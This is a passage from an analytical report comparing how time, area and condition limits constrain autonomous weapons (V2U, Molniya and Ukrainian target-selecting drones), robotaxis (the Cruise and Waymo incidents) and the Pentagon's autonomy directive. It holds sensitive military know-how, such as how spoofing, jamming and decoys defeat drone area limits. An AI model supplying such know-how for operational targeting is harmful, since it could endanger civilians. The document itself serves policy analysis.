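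Developers evidently expect recognition to get worse as conditions change. The Russian company Kronshtadt has built Mushtra-E, a system that retrains recognition networks on a unit's own recent footage, and one version is for use in the field. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* argued that drones with machine learning still needed people to identify targets or to retrain the software for new or complex environments. Retraining may well help, but it also changes the target profile, so test results for the old version may no longer apply.

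Decoys and camouflage exploit the same weakness. A dummy vehicle only has to reproduce the features the network uses, and camouflage only has to hide them. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian interview with an employee of the drone maker The Fourth Law, covers dummy targets. A successful decoy makes the drone strike the wrong object, which increases the danger to people nearby.

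### Following a target and selecting one

Most of the drones that news reports call AI drones do not select their own targets. A pilot usually flies a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. The radio link tends to fail near the target, where defenders have jammers and hills or buildings block the signal as the drone descends. Ukrainian troops therefore use software that locks on to an object and flies the drone by itself for the last few hundred metres, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*.

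Russia's Molniya, a cheap foam and plywood drone, normally works in much the same way. CSIS reports that an operator first locks on to a target, and the software then follows a moving, high-contrast patch in the picture, even if the link fails. The software doesn't classify the object. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025.

A drone that only follows a target a person has chosen can switch to the wrong object, such as a car that passes in front of the target. But the software works alone only briefly. At 100 kilometres per hour, the last 300 metres take about 11 seconds. A bus can arrive in that time, but the commander has much less to predict than with a munition that searches for hours.

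A Ukrainian interceptor for Shahed attack drones divides the work in the same way. An operator chooses the Shahed, and the interceptor locks on and destroys it. Hromadske's *Ukraine successfully tested an autonomous drone interceptor for Shaheds* quotes the defence minister's statement that the system automates 95% of the interception. That figure does not measure the system's accuracy. Shaheds are also an unusually favourable object class because they have nobody on board.

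Other systems are harder to classify. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the target groups on their screens. Just Security reports that the drones could then identify and prioritise targets within those groups after losing the radio signal. The Bumblebee, made by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, can match a target against a database and work with or without a pilot. The same model might therefore attack a target its pilot chose on one mission and select its own on the next.

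### What is known about V2U

V2U is the best-documented Russian drone that may select its own targets. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate (HUR) released details of it on 9 June 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). HUR had first noticed it at a military event in Kazan, Russia, in September 2024. The drone carries a warhead of up to three kilograms over 40 to 60 kilometres, and a petrol-engined version can fly more than 100 kilometres. Its computer, a small commercial module called the Jetson Orin from the American company Nvidia, is powerful enough to run a recognition network during flight.

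Early V2Us allowed a person to take over. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone* reported that operators could fly the drone manually through a Ukrainian mobile network. CSIS reports that V2Us from June and July 2025 contained mobile modems, while those that Ukrainian forces intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system.

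The later drones had no modem, which is strong evidence that nobody controlled them after launch. It is weaker evidence that they selected targets, because a drone without a link could also fly to fixed coordinates. The main evidence for target selection is the onboard computer, the recovered software and the drones' behaviour, and most public information about these comes from Ukrainian specialists.

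CSIS reports that in May 2025 seven V2U drones left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, flew in a circle and then attacked together. This is one of the least certain accounts of V2U. If it is right, the planned route did not work as an area limit. But Ukrainian forces were still finding modems in V2Us a month or two later, so a person may have redirected the group. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise one another by marks painted on their wings, but says this is an inference.

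CSIS's judgements are hard to reconcile. Its report on Russia says that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", while its *Defining Autonomy* says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", though V2U comes closest. The two papers may define autonomy differently, since *Defining Autonomy* uses the phrase for a machine that receives a goal and plans everything else itself. A weapon can select and strike targets without help and still fall well short of that. By the definition in this reference, V2U is probably an autonomous weapon system, at least in the versions without a modem.

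### Three deaths at a petrol station

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer reports that operators had programmed it to fly to that station. Once it was close, the software chose the exact object to strike, most likely the propane tanks. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building.

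Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence that no person was flying the drone. It was one of a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside, with stored pictures of the terrain and code that showed which kinds of targets the software had been trained to attack.

Reporters from The New York Times photographed the computers in two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The newspaper did not show wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Its account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in portraying Russian weapons as out of control. However, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) had reported such drones over the city on 3 July, so officials did not invent the story to explain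 the deaths.

This was probably not a false match. Local air-defence officials say that Russia had been aiming its test drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, so if they are right, people had put civilian objects in the permitted class. Better recognition would have made the drone more likely to hit the propane tanks, perhaps killing more people. The drone failed in flight, when it hit a wall that its software should have avoided.

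The search area was also small. A person had chosen the petrol station, and the software made the final selection among the objects there. Kramer calls the drone fully autonomous, but its operators knew much more about what it would strike than the operators of a V2U that could leave its route.

Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS fellow, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. CSIS's report on Russia does mention civilian casualties from V2U, but it doesn't say how many there were or whether anyone died.

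### Ukrainian tests and the quality of the evidence

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza wrote in August 2026 that there had been no reports of deaths from these systems.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that its drones had killed Russian soldiers during a 2024 test in what he called "Terminator Mode". He said the drones had no video feed or other link and would attack whatever they found in a particular area. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, according to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Such a weapon has practically no limit on object class, so protecting people depends almost entirely on the area limit, which fails if even one medic or farmer is inside the boundary.

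Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) states the claim as fact in its title. Both refer to the same report as AVbrief, so together the three provide little more evidence than a single interview with a manufacturer.

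Manufacturers have a reason to exaggerate their drones' autonomy, because it helps sell them. Governments want to look advanced to their allies and make the enemy look reckless. Ukraine also has no formal definition of autonomy, and its military uses "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A Ukrainian officer who calls a drone autonomous may therefore mean only that it has no pilot on board.

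Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes the Geran-4, a Russian attack drone from 2026, as detecting and striking targets on its own. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation, identifies a camera module on the Geran-4 that navigates by comparing the ground with stored pictures. A drone with that module can still be flying to a target that a person chose.

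| System or event | Who chose the target | Best public evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones with automatic final approach | A pilot | Several independent accounts of routine use | High |
| Standard Molniya, 2025 | An operator | CSIS, from Russian online channels and Ukrainian interviews | Fairly high |
| V2U without a modem, late 2025 | Probably the software | Ukrainian examination of recovered drones | Moderate |
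| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | An operator chose the station, and the software probably chose the object | Photographed computers, plus officials' account of the code | Moderate |
| Ukrainian tests in Crimea | The software | A statement by a former minister | Low to moderate |
| "Terminator Mode", 2024 | The software | One manufacturer's statement | Low |

### A boundary needs a position

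A time limit needs only a clock, but an area limit works only if the drone can determine its position. Most drones use satellite navigation for this. The signals are very weak at ground level, so a jammer can block them over a wide area. A transmitter can also spoof the receiver by imitating the signals. A jammed receiver can report that it has lost its position, whereas a spoofed one gives a wrong position that looks normal. The drone could then cross the boundary while its computer still placed it inside.

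Without satellites, a drone can estimate its movement from sensors that measure acceleration and rotation. This is inertial navigation, and no jammer can block it, but its errors grow. If the acceleration reading is wrong by a constant amount $b$, the position error after a time $t$ is roughly

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,t^2$$

Take an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the pull of gravity:

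| Time without a position fix | Position error |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 18 metres |
| 5 minutes | 450 metres |
| 10 minutes | 1,800 metres |

A search box like the one in the valley, eight kilometres by five, covers 40 square kilometres. If the drone's position may be wrong by up to 1.8 kilometres in any direction, the drone can be anywhere in an area of about 97 square kilometres while its computer places it inside the box. A planner could compensate by moving each side of the box inwards by 1.8 kilometres. The drone would then stay within the original boundary, but the new box would cover only 6 square kilometres, about 15% of the area the commander wanted to search.

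A camera can correct drift in a drone's estimate of its position. The drone compares the ground below with stored images of known locations, and each correct match removes the accumulated error. Tomahawk missiles used a version of this method in the 1980s. Molfar and AIN report that the equipment for it on Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kilograms, whereas a modern system can run on a computer the size of a credit card. V2U also navigates this way, using a laser to measure its height.

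Visual navigation can fail when two stretches of farmland look alike, as the height profiles on the Tomahawk's New England map did. It can also fail when snow, a harvest or a month of shelling has changed the ground so much that it no longer resembles the pictures.

Snow can therefore weaken the object-class limit and the area limit at once. It makes the network more likely to misclassify a lorry as a tank, and it makes the drone's estimate of its position less reliable. The area limit may then fail to make up for poor recognition. A time limit would still work if the clock is accurate, which is a good reason to set a short one whenever the ground has changed.

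Designers also have to decide whether a drone that can't find its position should stop searching, destroy itself or carry on. CSIS and Kramer describe how V2U and the Zaporizhzhia drones stay on course, but neither mentions a mechanism that disarms them outside a permitted area. Some of the AI-guided drones that Russia tested also failed to explode, adding to the unexploded weapons on the ground.

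### Drones that crossed borders

Drones from this war have entered neighbouring countries, though officials don't always agree on why. In August 2025 a drone came down in a field in south-eastern Estonia. Estonia's Internal Security Service thought it was probably a Ukrainian drone heading for a target in Russia, and that Russian jamming might have diverted it.

On the night of 9 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Poland, and Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down. Belarus said the drones had lost their way because of jamming. Poland's government rejected this and called the incursion deliberate. Jamming could explain one or two stray drones, but it is a less convincing explanation for so many in one night.

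The incursions have continued. OSW, a Polish research institute, wrote in July 2026 that, according to the Romanian government, F-16 fighters had shot down three drones. A shootdown by itself doesn't show whether a drone had strayed or was on its intended course.

These cases matter for area limits because even a drone with a fixed destination can end up far outside its planned route. They don't show that a camera-guided drone selected a target in a third country. But a drone that strayed while searching for vehicles would still use the same target profile, which could match a Polish lorry because it looks much the same from above as a Ukrainian one.

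### The case for these drones

The main argument for these systems is that jamming already cuts the operator's link to the drone in many cases. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026), Trench Art's article on Swift Beat's Hornet attack drone, quotes Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who spent six months with a Ukrainian drone team. He called standard piloted drones "highly susceptible to electronic-warfare jamming". Requiring a working link until impact would prevent many attacks on legitimate targets, and a drone that loses its link in mid-flight may crash in an unintended place.

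Autonomy would also protect pilots, who have become prime targets. CSIS estimates in *Defining Autonomy* that a single strike by a piloted drone takes three to six people, so an army short of soldiers has a strong reason to automate more of that work.

Defenders also argue that these drones could spare civilians. Kramer writes that an AI-guided drone can be more accurate than a munition that flies to coordinates, and reports that some experts think future weapons should be required to have AI. An artillery shell falls on its coordinates even if the tank has left and a family has stopped there. A drone with a camera could find the tank if it had moved 200 metres, or not attack if no object scored above the threshold.

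This argument is sound but limited, because it depends on what the alternative to the drone is. A drone that checks for a tank before striking may well be safer than a shell fired at an old position. It is probably less safe than a pilot with a clear picture, who might notice a child beside the tank or a crew with their hands up. If the alternative is no attack, a drone without a link can only add to the danger for civilians nearby, though it may protect soldiers whom the tank would have attacked.

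There is little evidence on how large any of these differences are. A fair test would use similar targets in similar places and count the wrong objects hit by autonomous drones, piloted drones and artillery. The claims Kramer reports don't include such a count. Interceptor statistics wouldn't provide this evidence either, because the open sky contains few of the things a drone could hit by mistake when searching a village.

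Zakharchenko reports that the AI-guided Molniyas may evade conventional drone detectors because they have no radio link, so residents could get less warning of an attack.

An army might still accept poor recognition. Molfar and AIN write that even a 25% error rate would not matter much to the attacker, because the drones are so cheap and numerous. But if all 2,200 of the Molniya-2s that Russia launched in September 2025 had selected their own targets, and a quarter had chosen the wrong object, they would have made 550 wrong strikes that month.

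## Robotaxis confined to approved streets and hours

An army might tolerate a cheap drone that often hits the wrong object, but a taxi company's cars have to drive among the public every day without hitting anyone. The company's permit therefore restricts the conditions in which the cars may drive rather than specifying an object class. These conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain, are the roads, hours, speeds and weather that the designers built the system for and the regulator has approved.

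The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains the industry's "Level 4" category. A Level 4 car does all the driving within particular areas or conditions. If something fails, it has to bring itself to a safe stop, because nobody on board is expected to take over.

### Cruise's first permit

In June 2022 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, received California's first permit to charge for rides in driverless cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves where and when such cars can run, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses the passenger service. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) confined Cruise to selected streets in San Francisco, outside the dense downtown core, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and at no more than 30 miles per hour. The cars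 could not use light-rail lanes or cross active railway lines. The CPUC announcement also barred them from operating in heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet or snow.

The commission had very little evidence about how safe the cars were. Driverless and test cars in its pilot programmes had carried passengers for fewer than two million miles. Cruise accounted for less than 1% of that, or under 20,000 miles, though it had driven much further in tests without passengers. Even 20,000 miles without a crash would only have shown, with 95% confidence, that Cruise's cars crashed less than once every 6,700 miles. The commission admitted that it could not describe the net effect on safety. It approved the service largely because quiet streets at night would limit the risk, whatever the car's error rate was.

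Cruise needed new approval to change the hours, area, type of road, speed range or weather in which its cars operated. It objected that this requirement would not make passengers safer. San Francisco and officials from three other cities wanted the same review if Cruise used more than the 30 cars it had proposed. The commission agreed that scale could matter but did not require a review for extra cars. This was a significant gap, because twice as many cars on the same streets will encounter about twice as many awkward situations.

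Cruise then asked to serve all of San Francisco at any hour and at up to 35 miles per hour, according to CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145*. The commission agreed in August 2023, which tripled the permitted hours. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the car's passenger was hurt. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) recounts that the DMV asked Cruise to scale back. Cruise agreed to halve its fleet, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 at night, which made fleet size a safety limit.

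### The crash of 2 October 2023

After the crash, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports into a single timeline.

At 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars set off. A woman then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane but stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

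| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's computer orders braking and steering | 19.1 |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 |
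| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath | up to 7.7 |
| 8.8 | It stops again, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

The car was within its limits, on a San Francisco street with a 25 mph speed limit and at an hour the extension allowed. The investigators did not name weather or darkness as a cause. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, but the system as designed could not handle the situation.

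The crash came 31 minutes before Cruise's service could have started under the 2022 permit, but the permit's hours might not have prevented it. They applied only to passenger service, and this car was empty, so it might have been out anyway. The same crash could also have happened at half past ten, within the permitted hours.

The software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for a collision between them. It lost track of her about a second after the Nissan hit her, then recognised her only intermittently. The robotaxi eventually braked because something occupied the road ahead. According to Exponent, it would have missed her if it had started braking when she entered its lane. That seems plausible, since stopping from 18.4 mph in 21.5 feet takes a deceleration of a little over half the pull of gravity, which an ordinary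 car can manage on a dry road.

### A safe response that caused further injury

When the robotaxi first stopped, the woman was underneath it. Its collision software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car's body blocked its laser sensors' view of much of the area near the bumper, so the computer had poor information about where she was. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the computer also had the car's position wrong. Together, these errors led the car to pull over when it should have stayed put.

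Pulling over was a planned safety measure, meant to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. After a scrape along the side, moving to the kerb is often sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may be hit from behind or block an ambulance. In this case a woman was underneath the car, and the manoeuvre dragged her along the road. She survived with severe injuries.

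The car began to move again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, although one of its cameras had a view of the woman's legs the whole time. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. They could see and hear what had happened but were too late to prevent it. The car stopped after 20 feet because a slipping wheel triggered a separate fault response. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

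Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would not have happened if the Nissan's driver had not hit the pedestrian. Koopman calls this "narrowly true" but argues that a robotaxi has to respond reasonably to other people's mistakes. Some Cruise staff thought it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an event, using phrases such as "insane hypothetical".

The staff's argument is reasonable for the first impact, though Exponent thought that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved. It is much weaker for the dragging. A rule could require a car that may have hit a person to stay still until someone has checked, and writing it wouldn't require foreseeing that a Nissan would throw a pedestrian into the next lane. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from the remote staff before moving. Such a rule would sometimes leave a car blocking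 traffic after a harmless bump, but that seems a small drawback.

Cruise also handled the aftermath badly. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Cruise's staff played or tried to play the full video, but poor internet connections disrupted playback in three of the meetings, and staff did not describe the dragging aloud. On 24 October, the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits, which covered deployment and testing without a driver (California State Assembly).

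### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, now runs a much larger service. Its fleet numbered 4,488 vehicles by November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California had also approved it to operate in a far larger area than Cruise ever could. *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (CBS News Los Angeles) reports that a November 2025 approval covered the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California.

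American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be about to cross. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and down its left side while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month after seeing a media report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) noted that similar incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

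Waymo's engineers traced the behaviour to two features that were each reasonable: the cars should stop for school buses, and they should avoid holding up priority vehicles, a category that includes school buses. The second feature had existed for some time without causing this problem, until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that some cars then stopped correctly but calculated that they were in the bus's way and drove on.

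The release affected 3,067 vehicles, another case of a fault that a whole fleet shares. Police or school authorities had issued 12 citations, and there had been no collisions. Waymo could also correct the whole fleet at once, and did so between 5 and 17 November.

The incidents continued after that. The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA about five more in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools while children were arriving and leaving, but Waymo declined.

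A later incident had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The NTSB found that five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, so human drivers don't set a high standard either.

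On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the 2025 fix had been adequate. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools close for much of the summer and a citation requires a camera or a witness.

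The limit Austin proposed would have helped in some cases. On 23 January 2026, at school drop-off time, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV within two blocks of a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. A ban on driving near schools at those hours would have kept the car away. But buses pick up children all along their routes, so such a ban would miss many of the encounters that worried Austin.

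Waymo said its car hit the child at a much lower speed than the roughly 14 mph its model predicted for a fully attentive human driver (Education Week, 2026). If the model is right, that is a real advantage. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) raises the wider question of whether the car should have been more cautious to begin with, given the school, the crossing guard and the other children nearby. Waymo's comparison cannot answer that question because it assumes that the car and the human driver start braking from the same speed.

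### Lanes that close overnight

Waymo had more trouble on freeways, where it began taking passengers in 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars were involved in 13 incidents at freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some had driven past ramp-closure signs. Waymo suspended freeway trips in May, recalled the software in June and returned to freeways later in the year.

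Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered the same closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, a car tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on another freeway, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the DMV's conclusion that driverless freeway trips posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV barred these trips on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped them in the other states too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five metropolitan areas that had freeway service. Waymo says none of the incidents caused a collision or an injury.

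Waymo filed two recalls later that month. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand, and Waymo had corrected that software before filing. The other concerned the closed lanes. Waymo had no software fix for that problem yet, so the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways.

These failures expose a weakness in operational design domains. A car needs only its position to stay within a boundary on a map, but an exclusion for fog, floods or roadworks works only if someone or something notices them. The car cannot tell from its position alone whether a lane that was open in the afternoon is closed at night. If it is bad at recognising closed lanes, a rule against entering them will not help much. A ban on all freeways will help, but it also prevents every safe freeway trip.

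People can sometimes notice dangerous conditions that the cars miss. In May 2026 Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, after some of its cars had driven into floodwater (SFist, 2026). California has created a more targeted tool, a temporary "do not enter" zone that local officials can send to a company in an emergency, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Cars already inside have to leave, and no others may enter. This turns a condition the car might misread into a boundary it can follow, but only once an official knows about the emergency.

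### What a good average leaves out

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company compares its crash rate per driverless mile with an estimated rate for human drivers in the places where it operates.

The result depends partly on that estimate. Police records miss many minor human crashes, so analysts adjust for them, and a different adjustment gives a different reduction. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it doesn't prove that a robotaxi is safer than a sober, careful driver in a new car. Even 200 million miles of driving gives little evidence about deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause only two or three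 over that distance. Injuries are common enough to compare with more confidence, and the estimate would have to be very wrong to account for the whole 82% reduction.

So the average may well be as good as Waymo says, and the school bus problem would hardly show up in it. The 12 citations came over about seven weeks and roughly 14 million miles, or about one per 1.2 million miles. No car hit anyone, so the citations added nothing to the crash rate.

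Suppose that driving consists of several kinds of situation. Let $s_i$ be the share of miles spent in situation $i$, and $r_i$ the number of injury crashes per million miles in it. The overall rate is

$$R = \sum_i s_i r_i$$

In this invented example, closed lanes account for one mile in 10,000, and the robotaxi is ten times as dangerous there as a human:

| | Human driver | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
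| Crashes per million miles, ordinary driving | 1 | 0.05 |
| Crashes per million miles, closed lanes | 20 | 200 |
| Overall rate | 1.00 | 0.07 |

The robotaxi's overall rate is 93% lower than the human rate, although road workers have good reason to fear it. If the company moved into places where closed lanes made up one mile in 1,000, the robotaxi's rate would rise to 0.25 with no change in the software. That would still be about 75% lower than the human rate on the same roads, but more than three times the robotaxi's earlier rate.

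This supports keeping the cars on the road as well as restricting them. On these figures, replacing human drivers with robotaxis would prevent most injuries, so a regulator who banned the whole fleet because of the closed lanes would probably cause more harm than the ban prevented. California's response in November was more proportionate, since it let Waymo keep serving ordinary streets. But regulators can remove a dangerous situation from the domain only after someone has identified it, which has usually taken several incidents for Waymo and took a severe injury for Cruise.

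### Easier conditions than a weapon has

Robotaxis have advantages over the weapons in earlier sections. Nobody is building decoys to confuse them, and companies can test them extensively on the same streets where they will carry passengers. Companies drove more than nine million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them without a driver, according to the California State Assembly's paper. The RAF's trials of Brimstone, by comparison, consisted of 22 firings.

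Reporting is also compulsory. Waymo told NHTSA about the child in Santa Monica on the day of the crash and filed the required report five days later, whereas the US Air Force left some of its Gulf War minefields unrecorded. But the reporting rules have gaps. NHTSA learned of the first known school bus case from the media, and Cruise's meetings with regulators show that what regulators learn can depend heavily on what a company chooses to point out.

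A car can also stop, which a missile in flight cannot. Similarly, the US directive on autonomous weapons requires a weapon that can't keep to its limits to end the attack or request operator input. On a city street, stopping is usually the safest response when the car's computer has an uncertain reading of the situation. But stopping in a fast freeway lane can be dangerous, and Koopman notes that Cruise's cars had obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco. Designers therefore program cars to move out of the way in some situations. In San Francisco and again beside the school bus in Atlanta, the car had already stopped, and its moving again caused the injury in San Francisco and the danger in Atlanta.

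## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

A missile that strays outside its permitted area can't stop and wait for help. The Pentagon's rule for this situation is in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which applies to everyone in the department who designs, buys, tests or uses autonomous weapons. The department issued the directive in November 2012 and renewed it in 2017 without substantive changes, according to Human Rights Watch. It issued a revised version in January 2023, which is still the latest public text.

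The directive sets rules for design and testing and requires senior officials to approve certain weapons, but it doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. It doesn't cover mines, which have their own policy. Human Rights Watch points out that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones.

### A limit on place as well as time

In 2012 the Department of Defense required a weapon to complete its engagements "in a timeframe consistent with commander and operator intentions". A munition could meet that requirement by striking on time, even if it had crossed a border. In 2023 the department added limits on "geographic area" and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". These constraints could include weather, altitude or a limit on the number of engagements, though the directive gives no examples. If the weapon can't complete an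 engagement within the limits, it must end the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing.

The clause sets no maximum area or duration. Suppose one commander gives a loitering munition 20 minutes to search five square kilometres, and another gives the same model nine hours to search 5,000. Both uses satisfy the clause if the munition does what its commander intended. The clause therefore protects people outside the limits the commander sets, while people inside them depend on the commander's judgment, the rules of engagement and the law of war.

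The directive also leaves "engagement" undefined. If an engagement starts only when the weapon selects a target, a nine-hour search beforehand might not count towards the timeframe. Counting the search would fit the purpose of the clause better, but the wording doesn't settle whether it counts.

### What the weapon has to detect

To follow the stop-or-ask rule, a weapon must detect that it is outside its limits or about to leave them. It needs only a clock to check the time limit, but checking the area limit requires navigation, which can drift badly without regular position fixes.

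Environmental limits are harder still. If testers have only dry-weather evidence for a recognition program, a commander might rule out using the munition in snow. The munition then needs a way to recognise snow, or someone has to check the forecast and accept the risk that it is wrong. Waymo's cars had the same difficulty with floodwater and closed lanes.

A weapon needs a radio link to get input from its operator, and an enemy may be jamming that link. Designers of a weapon for such conditions would have to make it end the engagement if it receives no input. The directive doesn't specify what should then happen to the munition and its live warhead.

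The directive's glossary lists causes of failure that could lead to an unintended engagement. Some of these would leave the area and time limits working, while others would disable them. The causes below are the Pentagon's, but the assessments of their effects are not:

| Cause of failure | Likely effect on the area and time limits |
|---|---|
| Human error | The weapon may keep exactly to the wrong limits, for example after a typing mistake in the coordinates |
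| Faulty human-machine interaction | The limits may hold, but the weapon may become active before its operator expects, as the Patriot launchers did in April 2003 |
| Malfunctions | A broken clock or navigation unit can disable a limit |
| Degraded communications | Built-in limits hold, but the weapon can't ask for input |
| Software coding errors | The limits hold unless the error is in the code that enforces them |
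| Cyberattack or tampering in the supply chain | An attacker could change or remove the limits |
| Jamming | The weapon may lose its position, but it can detect the loss and stop |
| Spoofing | The weapon can leave the area without detecting it |
| Decoys | The limits hold, but the weapon strikes the wrong object inside them |
| Unanticipated situations on the battlefield | The limits hold, but people the planners didn't expect may be inside them |

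Spoofing is the worst case for the stop-or-ask rule, because the weapon checks its limits against position data that the enemy has falsified. When the weapon encounters decoys or unexpected civilians, it is still inside its limits, so the rule does not make it stop or ask.

The Pentagon also changed its definition of an unintended engagement in 2023. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" unintended people or objects, and the new one covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch worries that this leaves out indirect harm, such as damage to civilian infrastructure near the target. An official told the group that the Pentagon had meant to broaden the definition. The worry seems somewhat overstated, because both versions also include unacceptable levels of collateral damage. But in both, what counts as "unacceptable" depends partly on the commander's intent, so the commander's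 choices again set much of the standard.

### How much testing is enough

The 2012 version stated that testing, training and doctrine would "ensure" that weapons kept to the limits. The 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence" that they will. *Noteworthy* (Scharre, 2023), a line-by-line commentary, calls this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave, but "sufficient" is vague without a numerical threshold.

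Suppose that a weapon breaks its limits on a share $p$ of missions. The chance that it passes $n$ independent test missions without a breach is $(1-p)^n$. For testers to be confident to a level $C$ that the true share is below $p$, they need at least

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

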